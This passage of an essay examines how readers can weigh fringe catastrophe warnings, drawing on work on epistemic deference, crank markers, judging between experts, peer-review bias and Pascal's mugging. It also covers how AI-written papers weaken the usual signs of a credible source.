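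Philosophers had reached similar conclusions well before 2010. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A layperson may be unable to carry out an expert's inquiry, or even to understand or assess the evidence it produces. Hardwig believed in relativity but had struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he doubted he could ever master the case for it. He still thought his belief was rational, because he had good reasons to believe that physicists had good reasons for it.

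Hardwig's view is hardest to accept when the layperson has thought of an objection. He allows that the objection might be devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is, so the layperson may have to accept that it is a bad one "even though it still seems good to him". He makes an exception when there is reason to think the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can check the argument directly. When the experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layperson should suspend belief if possible.

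Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three strategies for an ordinary person facing a public controversy: adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgment, or assessing the arguments personally. If the experts agree, a person who assesses the arguments and reaches the same view has gained nothing. Someone who reaches a different view is more likely to be mistaken than the experts are, and someone who reaches no view has probably missed a truth they could have learned from the experts. If the experts disagree despite their advantages, an amateur is unlikely to do better. Huemer compares the choice to having two measuring devices, one 80 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent, when only one can be used.

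Someone deciding about a risk can often use both, and needs a probability more than a yes or no. Suppose the two devices make independent errors and the odds start out even. If the better device reports danger, the probability of danger is 80 per cent. It rises to 86 per cent if the weaker device also reports danger and falls to 73 per cent if it reports safety. The weaker device never reverses the answer, but it changes how much a precaution is worth. Huemer considers a compromise like this but rejects it for ordinary people, arguing that they would give their own impressions too much weight and have too little to gain to justify the risk. He may be right about most people's habits, but someone who knew their own error rate could weight their impressions accordingly.

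Huemer also describes a puzzle that readers can use to check themselves. An undergraduate sincerely tells a professor that, after taking a course in critical thinking and studying the question thoroughly, he has concluded that a certain theory of ethics is correct. Few professors would adopt the theory on his word. Huemer asks why the student should be persuaded by study that is too weak to persuade them. The same question applies to a reader who has spent a month on the Sequences. If the verdict of a stranger with the same education and reading would move that reader only slightly, it is hard to see why the reader's own verdict should count for much more.

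Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, replies that following the experts already takes critical thinking, because a person has to work out who the relevant experts are and what most of them believe. He adds that a novice sometimes finds a counterexample that an experienced theorist has missed. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) also argues that Huemer wrongly portrays critical thinkers as people who reject all reliance on others' authority.

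Other defenders of independent thought accept that deferring is usually a more reliable way to get an answer, but value thinking for oneself for other reasons. Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, points out that people who know the reasons for a belief can tell when new evidence undermines it. His example is Bill, who believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine. If a set of nutrition studies turns out to be seriously flawed, Bill can't tell whether his belief depended on them. Even someone who fails to reach an answer may come to understand the debate. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, argues that the benefit goes mainly to other people. This fits Alexander's reason for being glad that some people never learn helplessness. None of these replies shows that a novice's verdict is likely to be correct.

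Huemer's own exception is more useful to someone defending a fringe risk claim. He allows that laypeople may do better judging for themselves when the issue is not very difficult and many of the experts, perhaps because of bias, have made no serious effort to assess the arguments. The reader therefore needs reason to think both that the experts have not looked properly and that a person who did could settle the matter. Pointing out that experts can be biased isn't enough, since ordinary people can be too.

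### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Experts also misjudge arguments in their own fields. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes instead of 46. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give this and other examples to show why nobody should take the probability in a risk assessment at face value. They use an elementary formula, in which X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound:

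P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can give only the probability if its argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's figure. The true rate of seriously flawed arguments may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

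Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated, in about 30 steps, that the chance of its producing a particle that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument was flawed but its conclusion seems to have been right.

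The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, went much further in a talk at Oxford, where he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No outsider could reasonably be that confident, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics must be vastly greater. The written analysis is more persuasive than the number because it does not rely on a single argument. It argues that such black holes would evaporate, that if they did not, they could not shed their electric charge, and that if they could, old stars would not have lasted as long as they have. Ord and colleagues regard independent arguments like these as the best way to reduce the chance that the conclusion depends on one undetected error.

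Alexander (2010) made the same point on LessWrong that December, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. His example was an election model that gave the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Someone with no other information should be much less sure than that, because the model may be wrong.

Doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk if the argument concludes that disaster is almost impossible, and lowers it if the argument concludes that disaster is almost certain. The reduction can be very large when the argument is a long chain of plausible steps, because small errors in judging each step compound. Suppose a warning depends on ten steps, and a reader gives each a 95 per cent chance of being right, assuming that the earlier ones are. The probability that all ten hold is then about 60 per cent. If the reader is slightly overconfident and each step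 deserves only 85 per cent, the probability is about 20 per cent. With twenty steps, the same correction lowers it from 36 per cent to 4 per cent.

The 20 per cent is the probability that the argument is sound, and the conclusion may be true even if the argument is not. If a reader would give the disaster a 10 per cent chance after finding a flaw in the ten-step argument, the total is 20 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 80, or 28 per cent. A critic can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Multiplying the probabilities is fair only if the conclusion depends on every step and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps being true. Steps that depend on the same assumption tend to be true or false together.

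Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since no argument can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the possibilities cancel out. Anyone who issues a warning therefore still has to give some reason to expect more danger from one choice than from the other.

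### Measuring and improving one's judgment

Readers can estimate their own error rates by practising on disputes that experts have settled. Alexander recommends this in a later post, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, where he defends the time he spent reviewing studies of ivermectin, a drug some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. When experts strongly agree, he writes, a person can work through the evidence, see whether they reach the same answer, and if not, find out where they went wrong. The exercise works best if the reader doesn't already know the accepted answer and writes down a verdict before looking it up.

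Readers need a lot of practice to justify much confidence in their own verdicts. A reader who correctly rejects twenty false arguments in a row might still fall for as many as 14 per cent of such arguments in the long run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, being convinced by an argument would have a likelihood ratio of just under six, enough to raise a prior of 1 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. Settled disputes may also be easier to judge than open ones, and a good score on medical claims is weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

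Reading cranks who contradict one another is a quicker test of a reader's judgment. If five theories are mutually incompatible and all five seem proven, the reader has accepted at least four false arguments. Calculating an error rate also requires counting the theories that failed to convince. To test their judgment of catastrophe warnings, a reader could study the best case for several that can't all be true, such as forecasts that give incompatible causes for the same coming collapse.

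A reader can also wait to judge an argument until they have read the best rebuttal. Suppose this reduces the share of true claims that convince the skilled reader from 80 per cent to 70, and the share of false ones from 20 per cent to 5. The likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 14, and a claim that still convinces the reader has a 12 per cent chance of being true, up from 4. This helps only if rebuttals weaken false claims more than true ones, and they did not seem to for Alexander when he was reading about Velikovsky. For risk assessments, Ord and colleagues suggest a more organised process in which one team of experts tries to assess the danger objectively, another tries to show that it is real, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work.

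Fringe claims often lack a good rebuttal. As a teenager, Alexander believed a book that placed a lost civilisation under the sea, and he learned to scuba dive and saw what looked like underwater pyramids. The sceptics he consulted told him that only stupid or racist people believed such things, and none explained the pyramids. He eventually learned enough geology to understand how natural processes can make rocks look artificial, but by his account the whole episode took five years. The sceptics had been right about Atlantis. People who find a claim absurd tend to answer it carelessly whether or not it is true, so a bad rebuttal is only weak evidence in the claim's favour.

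## What can be learned from the source

The sceptics who answered Alexander so badly were right about Atlantis, and he could have reached their conclusion sooner by asking who believed in it and what else those people believed. Some facts about a source, such as a boastful preface, can be seen at a glance, while others, such as how an author's earlier predictions turned out, take work to find. The easiest facts to see are mostly the weakest evidence, partly because an author can change them at will.

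### Crank markers

A crank marker is a visible trait thought to be commoner among people with worthless theories. The American science writer Martin Gardner, in *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* (1957), drew up the best-known list after reading his way through the crank literature in the New York Public Library. His book first appeared in 1952 and, according to Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002), grew out of an article he had published two years before that. He thought the most important trait was isolation, by which he meant having no fruitful contact with other researchers. Cranks also tend towards paranoia, he wrote, and sincere ones are likely to show it in five ways:

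1. The crank is convinced of his own genius.
2. He looks down on everyone else in the field as stupid and ignorant.
3. He believes that journals and learned societies persecute him unjustly.
4. He feels compelled to attack the greatest scientists and the best-established theories.
5. He often writes in a complex jargon, using terms he has coined himself.

Some of these traits bear on whether a theory is true, and others mainly on its author's manners or status. It is bad manners to think oneself a genius, but some people are right about it. Contempt for colleagues matters more, because an author who takes every critic for a fool will not learn from criticism. Isolation also matters, because an isolated author has nobody to catch mistakes. A complaint of persecution may be accurate if the journals did reject the work unread. Jargon is a problem when it stops readers from checking a claim,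 but people in every new field coin terms, and Yudkowsky coins many in his essays.

Attacking well-established theories is good evidence of error, because such theories are usually right. But a reader who gave the claim a low prior for contradicting established science has already taken that into account. The same goes for rejection by experts. Experts have rejected or neglected all fringe risk claims, so this can't help a reader tell the sound ones from the rest.

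Gardner based the label "crank" on "the technical criteria by which theories are evaluated", not on personal traits, and applied it to people who persist in views that all the available evidence contradicts. He picked out worthless theories and then described the people who held them, so his list lacks the comparison group needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 60 per cent of cranks believe themselves persecuted, and only 2 per cent of ordinary scientists do. The trait then looks like overwhelming evidence. But readers need to tell cranks apart from dissenters who turn out to be right, and if perhaps 30 per cent of those dissenters feel persecuted, some with good reason, the likelihood ratio is only two.

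Gardner mentioned two such people. Robert Mayer was a psychotic German physician who discovered the conservation of energy, and Ignaz Semmelweis met strong professional prejudice when he insisted that doctors disinfect their hands before attending births. Gardner warned against comparing living eccentrics with them, because science had since become much more open to new ideas. A review of one of his later collections in The New York Review of Books went further, saying that "quacks grade to cranks and cranks to geniuses" by very fine steps.

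The mathematical physicist John Baez, in *The Crackpot Index*, turned observations like Gardner's into a score. A version was already going round Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, by August 1993, when NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) reprinted it and tentatively attributed it to him. In his 1998 version, a "potentially revolutionary" contribution to physics starts with a credit of minus 5 points and gains points for each fault. These are some of them:

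| Fault | Points | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A logically inconsistent statement | 3 | Truth |
| Keeping to such a statement despite careful correction | 5 | Truth, and how the author takes criticism |
| A word in capital letters | 5 | Manners |
| Opening with how long one has worked on the theory | 10 | Status |
| Using a new term without properly defining it | 10 | Whether anyone can check the theory |
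| Naming something after oneself | 20 | Manners |
| Comparing oneself to Galileo | 40 | Status, and how the author takes rejection |
| Claiming a revolutionary theory but giving no concrete testable predictions | 50 | Whether anyone can check the theory |

The scores are partly a joke, and some give more weight to weaker evidence. A logical inconsistency earns three points and a comparison with Galileo earns 40, although one inconsistency can refute a theory and someone vain enough to make the comparison may still be right. Finding an inconsistency also requires evaluating the argument directly, which a reader who needs a checklist may not be able to do. The 50 points for untestable theories seem deserved. Someone who warns of human extinction can't offer the extinction itself as a test, but can usually predict what should happen before it.

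### Counting one trait three times

Checklists encourage people to add up markers as if each were independent evidence. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5 per cent chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 19. Its author boasts of genius, insults other researchers and complains of persecution, and each of these markers is three times as common with unsound claims as with sound ones. If the markers are independent, the reader should divide the odds by three for each one, which gives odds of 1 to 513, or about 0.2 per cent.

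But a single trait, such as grandiosity, could easily produce all three. A man who is sure of his own genius will tend to conclude that those who disagree with him are fools and that the journals that reject him are prejudiced. If the boast already reveals the trait, and the insults and complaints always accompany that trait, they add no further evidence. The reader should then divide the odds by three only once, which gives 1 to 57, or 1.7 per cent.

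Out of a thousand such claims, the calculation that assumes independence gives two sound ones, when there are really about 17. The right answer will usually lie between the two. If boastful authors with unsound claims are only one and a half times as likely to insult people as boastful authors with sound ones, and the complaints add a further factor of 1.2, the chance that a claim is sound is about 1 per cent.

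Gardner presents all five traits as symptoms of one condition, which suggests that the overlap is large. Baez's index has the same flaw as the calculation that treats the traits as independent. Adding points works like multiplying likelihood ratios, so an author who mentions Galileo, the Inquisition and the hidebound establishment in one paragraph collects points several times for a single grievance.

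### Choosing between experts

Readers often face a dispute between two people who both appear to be experts. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could be justified in trusting one over the other. He listed five possible sources of evidence about the two: their arguments, other experts' agreement with them, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

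A novice usually can't judge the technical premises of an argument, but can watch how each expert responds to the other. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes and he never rebuts hers, she seems to know more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice first draws a conclusion about the experts and then uses it to draw one about the question. He warns that quick, polished answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

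His method is also weak when people on one side have devoted their lives to the dispute. Gardner retells George Bernard Shaw's account of a meeting where a flat-earth speaker silenced everyone who objected. The speaker had heard the objections hundreds of times, while his opponents had probably never had to defend a round Earth. Experts who ignore a fringe claim are at the same disadvantage when they have to answer it.

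Counting the experts on each side seems safer, but Goldman shows that it can mislead as badly as counting markers. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X mean that the guru believes a claim, and Y that a follower does. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is:

[P(X | true) ÷ P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) ÷ P(Y | X, false)]

The part on the left is the evidence from the guru. If the follower is just as likely to accept the guru's false beliefs as the true ones, the part on the right is one, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. This holds whether the follower agrees always or only 40 per cent of the time. Another believer counts as extra evidence only if they had some chance of noticing the guru's mistake, for example by running their own experiment or looking for objections the guru had missed. This is why Goldman would not side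 with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered them.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could matter, for example, if they choose their leader well. Suppose an expert is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. If a claim starts at 50 per cent, the expert's endorsement raises its probability to 70 per cent. Suppose also that well-informed people are twice as likely to follow a good expert as a useless one. Learning that such a person follows this expert raises the probability to about 77 per cent, even if the follower has never thought about the claim. This follower counts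 as evidence only to the extent that they can tell good experts from useless ones. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because such a follower is more likely to agree with the expert when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate is good evidence that someone knows the field, but it helps much less when the dispute is about whether something fundamental in the field is wrong.

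Information about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Part of this gap may be innocent, for example if companies pay to study drugs that already look good, but the gap is large enough that a reader should still care who paid. In a dispute about a risky technology, both sides may have something to gain, since one sells the technology and the other raises money by warning about it. Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole discipline is a harder case, because the colleagues a novice would consult have it too.

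Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has about an expert. Novices can use them because some statements that only an expert could judge at first become easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will know on the day. A person who keeps getting such things right must know something others don't, particularly when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine. The novice can then also place some trust in people whom that expert trained or recommends.

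Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find a person's track record. Someone who warns of an unprecedented catastrophe can't have a record of predicting it, so a reader has to rely on the person's forecasts about related matters, if they made any that were precise enough to be proved wrong. The reader also has to count the failures, because people tend to talk about the views that turned out to be right. A person who holds 20 unpopular views, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being right, has a 64 per cent chance of being right about at least one.

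### Checking a source on the web

Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman about laypeople's ability to assess experts. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she proposed that laypeople judge whether scientists are experts, whether they are honest, whether they respond responsibly to criticism, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. She argued that, on global warming, anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply these criteria.

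Anderson's scale of expertise rises from laypeople to scientists in other fields, then to active researchers on the question, and finally to the leaders of their field. Signs of dishonesty include financial conflicts of interest, plagiarism and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Irresponsible scientists avoid peer review, announce findings to the press before their colleagues have seen them, or repeat a claim without answering the objections to it. In Anderson's example, a creationist says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the creationist repeats that there are none. An onlooker who knows nothing about whales can see that the creationist has not answered. Such a failure to answer is much better evidence than a boast or a coined term, because it shows how a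 person responds to correction.

Global warming is a favourable test of the criteria because it has a large research field, surveys of expert opinion and official reports. Even there, calling the criteria "easy" to apply seems too strong. A person who left school at 18 may struggle to find and read a review of the scientific literature, and usually only another specialist would notice fabricated data. With a fringe risk claim, there may be no field to consult. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it. But people who suspend judgment still have to decide what to do about a possible danger, and experts in the nearest field may agree that a warning is silly without having looked into it.

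Education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates work through the same tasks in assessing online sources. One task was to compare two web articles about bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the other from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for American children's doctors. The College is a far smaller group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All 10 fact-checkers judged the Academy's page more reliable, but only five historians and five students did. Sixteen students preferred the College's page.

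The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and looked at the logo, the references and the web address. The fact-checkers left it almost at once and opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, and it also took much less time. The samples were small, and the task suited people whose job is to find out who runs a website. It also tested whether they could identify a reputable source, not whether they could find out who is right about bullying. But the result fits the sensible rule of preferring evidence that the author does not control. Lateral reading works less well on a group so obscure that only its supporters and a few people mocking it have written about it.

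### What a famous name does to reviewers

Peer review is supposed to supply this kind of independent evidence. In 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested how much it depends on the author's name. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper for a journal. The Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, some only Inoua's, and some neither. The invitations to these reviewers named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to take part.

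All the reviewers read the same text. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw Smith's.

The experiment used a single paper, and nobody knows which of the three figures it deserved. A reviewer could also defend some of the difference by saying that a laureate is more likely to have got the hard-to-check parts right. But a reader who is impressed that a paper passed peer review, and impressed again that a Nobel laureate wrote it, counts some of the laureate's reputation twice. That reputation already helped the paper pass review. Similarly, if reviewers reject unknown authors partly for being unknown, a rejection is weaker evidence of a flaw in an unknown author's paper than in a famous author's.

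### The correct contrarian cluster

Anderson counts it against scientists if they promote crackpot theories in other subjects. In December 2009 Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version of this idea on LessWrong. He supposed that willingness to voice unpopular views is a general trait, so a person who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He expected a smaller group of these contrarians to hold unpopular views because they reason well, and he called this group the correct contrarian cluster.

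To find them, he suggested polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of disputed questions and scoring them on a few whose answers he considered certain. He would then see what else the high scorers believed. If they were unusually sympathetic to cold fusion, for instance, he would look at it more seriously. In principle, a reader could learn something about economics this way without studying it.

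Yudkowsky offered three test questions. He thought the right answers were that God does not exist, that the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct (every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own world), and that "zombies" physically identical to humans but without consciousness could not exist. He had argued for these answers at length. A commenter asked how anyone who couldn't follow the mathematics could be certain of many-worlds when physicists disagreed about it. Yudkowsky replied that the test answers only have to be true, and that respondents could reach them by trusting the right physicists.

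That reply helps only people who already agree with him. Physicists still disagree about quantum mechanics, and when the journal *Nature* surveyed more than a thousand of them in 2025, about 15 per cent favoured many-worlds. To anyone who doubts many-worlds, his three-question poll would pick out people who think like Yudkowsky, whether or not they are right. It can't help anyone decide whether to trust Yudkowsky himself, because he would get full marks. He also pointed out that the three questions resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a question about diet, and that adding more would raise the chance that one of the answers was wrong. He said that "meta should be spice, not meat," and that he mostly relied on examining the arguments.

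A fairer test would use questions that evidence has since settled, such as whether people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture, which archaeologists long believed was the first there. It would score people only when they disagreed with the experts, because someone who always agrees with experts will do well without showing any ability to spot their mistakes. Even then, the test would be informative only if people who are right about archaeology also tend to be right about economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments are encouraging, since the same small group of amateurs kept outperforming everyone else. But the questions were mostly about world politics and economics, and skill at those may not extend to physics or to machines that nobody has built.

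### When a sound claim looks like crankery

In another post that month, Yudkowsky described what he called the contrarian status catch-22. The first people to support a strange new idea will be those who least mind standing out. They are likely to hold other strange views and to express them tactlessly. The idea then gets a reputation for attracting arrogant oddballs, and careful people avoid it so they won't be taken for one. A true idea can therefore acquire most of the crank markers within a few years.

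Yudkowsky's example was a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had told him that many-worlds itself did not make him uncomfortable, but "the air of satisfaction that often comes with it" did. Yudkowsky took this as a reaction to status. He argued that people rarely accuse a professor of arrogance for confidently stating the usual view, even when the arguments for it are weaker.

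Yudkowsky had an obvious interest in the argument, and Robin Hanson objected to it in the comments. Hanson wrote that most smug contrarians hold many contrarian beliefs, and he suspected that even the clever ones were, on average, right far too rarely to justify their smugness. Both points can be right. The catch-22 explains why sound fringe claims often come with markers, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to one, but it doesn't raise the prior, which Hanson thinks is low. Another commenter advised contrarians to appear normal apart from the one belief they wanted to promote, and Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't. If contrarians took that advice, their manner would mostly reveal how good they were at politics.

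The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had more reason than most to resent scientific orthodoxy. During the First World War he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber thought it conflicted with what physicists then knew about the forces between atoms, and most chemists preferred a rival theory by Irving Langmuir. Around 1930 quantum mechanics explained the kind of force Polanyi's theory needed, but the theory wasn't generally accepted until decades later. Polanyi was a respected chemist, so a checklist of crank markers would hardly have flagged him.

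Writing in *Science* in 1963, he nevertheless defended the system that had rejected him. He thought the mistake was unavoidable. Scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view of nature is faulty, he argued, because otherwise they would spend their time chasing errors, and as a result they will sometimes disregard something true. Gardner, a critic of pseudoscience, had written much the same. He thought some "pig-headed orthodoxy" was necessary for the health of science, and quoted a professor's remark that a complete physics textbook would be only part of the answer to Velikovsky.

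If Polanyi is right, experts will reject many claims without examining them, and will be right to do so. Such a rejection tells an outsider little except that most claims of that kind are false, which the outsider already had reason to believe. A mistaken rejection can also do more harm when the claim is a warning. Chemists could wait several decades for a better theory of gases on surfaces, but people living below a failing dam need to know before it breaks. A reader might therefore agree that a journal was right to reject a warning and still want somebody to investigate it.

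### Cheap imitation

Authors have a reason to fake any marker that readers rely on. The American College of Pediatricians had a professional-looking website, and 16 of 25 Stanford students trusted it. Until recently, though, writing something that looked like a scientific paper took some training. Gardner observed that most cranks were not well enough informed to produce "even a surface resemblance to a significant study". With language models, people can now produce that resemblance without the training.

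Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on papers from three large preprint servers, where scientists share work before peer review. Authors who appeared to have started using language models then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on the other two servers. Complex, polished writing had been a modest sign of a better paper, but among papers that AI seemed to have helped write, the more elaborate ones were less likely to be published in a journal.

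In October 2025 the people who run arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless the papers had already passed peer review. They said AI had made such papers quick and easy to write. On 1 October 2026 they limited every submitter to two papers a month, a cap they called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, *Times Higher Education* reported.

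A rise in submissions doesn't show that the average paper is wrong, and AI also writes papers that are correct and important, so signs of its use should not become a new crank marker. The old markers have become less informative. Suppose that 60 per cent of unsound fringe papers used to look amateurish, compared with 20 per cent of sound ones. Sound papers were then twice as likely as unsound ones to look professional, so a professional appearance raised a 5 per cent prior probability that a claim was sound to about 9.5 per cent. If AI reduces the share of unsound papers that look amateurish to 25 per cent, and the share of sound ones stays the same, a professional appearance raises that prior to only 5.3 per cent.

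Some institutions now ask for evidence that is harder to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work, because its committee found that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Videos may well help identify authors who don't understand their own papers, but they will be less useful for screening out the people Gardner wrote about, who understood their theories thoroughly and would explain them to anyone who would listen.

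## Deciding which fringe warnings to read

A reader interested in fringe warnings will soon find far more of them than they have time to read. Choosing a method therefore means deciding how much time each warning deserves.

### What a reading is worth

Suppose a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being sound. Compared with ignoring it, acting on it gains 8,000 units if it is sound and loses 100 if it isn't. Reading the argument properly takes 10 units. The unit could be pounds or hours, as long as it is the same throughout. Acting without reading has an expected gain of 80 and an expected loss of 99, so it isn't worth doing.

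The skilled reader from earlier finds 80 per cent of sound warnings and 20 per cent of unsound ones convincing. If this reader acts only when convinced, the sound warnings contribute 0.01 × 0.8 × 8,000, or 64. False alarms subtract 0.99 × 0.2 × 100, or about 20. Subtracting another 10 for the reading leaves a net gain of about 34.

A reader who falls for 75 per cent of unsound warnings gains the same 64 but now loses 74 to false alarms. A warning that convinces this reader has only a 1.07 per cent chance of being sound, and acting is worthwhile only above 1.23 per cent. It is therefore sensible for this reader to ignore the warning whatever the argument seems to show, so the 10 spent reading it is wasted. Reading a warning can be worthwhile only if the reader might act differently as a result.

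Source evaluation takes so little effort that a reader can use it on many warnings at once. Suppose there are 1,000 warnings like this one, of which ten are sound. A source check takes one unit of effort per warning and passes 60 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the rest. The table compares three policies for the skilled reader.

| Policy | Time spent | Sound warnings acted on | Net gain |
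|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 34,200 |
| Read 205 at random | 2,050 | 1.6 | 7,000 |
| Check every source, then read the 105 that pass | 2,050 | 4.8 | 34,400 |

Checking sources first gains almost five times as much as reading at random in the same amount of time. But it also means discarding four of the ten sound warnings, and someone with time to read everything would do about as well without it. The figures are also based on the assumption that unsound warnings that pass the check are no more convincing than those that fail it. This may be optimistic, because people who can make themselves look credible can often argue well too.

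### When the claimant names the stakes

High stakes justify investigating less likely dangers, which is why people look into a faint smell of gas. In the example, reading the warning is worthwhile if it has at least a 0.47 per cent chance of being sound. If acting on a sound warning gained 80,000 instead of 8,000, a chance of 0.05 per cent would be enough.

If the stakes rise further, to 80,000, and the chance stays at the original 1 per cent, acting without reading is worth about 700. Reading first is worth only 610, because the reader would wrongly dismiss a fifth of the sound warnings. On these figures, the reader does better to act without investigating. A claimant can bring this about without offering any better evidence if the reader accepts their word about the stakes.

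Yudkowsky described the extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number of threatened deaths can grow far faster than any reasonable estimate of the threat's probability shrinks. One commenter pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so we can't dismiss the threat by assuming that paying is just as likely to cause the deaths.

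*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal how likely it is that the mugger has magic powers and will keep a promise. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. His practical mistake is stating his probability before the mugger has named the prize.

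Yudkowsky would not pay, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why refusing was rational. He also worried that an AI built to follow the arithmetic would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger.

### Discounting rough estimates

Some donors told Holden Karnofsky that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else. He thought they were reasoning like Bostrom's Pascal, and he answered them in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

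He argued that a rough estimate is a noisy measurement, and that people should adjust it towards what they expected beforehand, adjusting more when the estimate is noisier. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate did this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each giving the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and a beer with a hundred would score 4.88.

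For charities, Karnofsky used a formula worked out by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Suppose the values of a person's possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates that one action is worth X, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of s. The adjusted value is:

X ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 is adjusted to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10. The error in a mugger's figure is as large as the figure itself, so the adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + X²). A claimed value of 1 then becomes 0.5, a claimed 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claimed 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, larger unsupported claims have smaller adjusted values. Assuming that the claim is 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong isn't enough, since the mugger can offset that by multiplying the promise by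 10,000.

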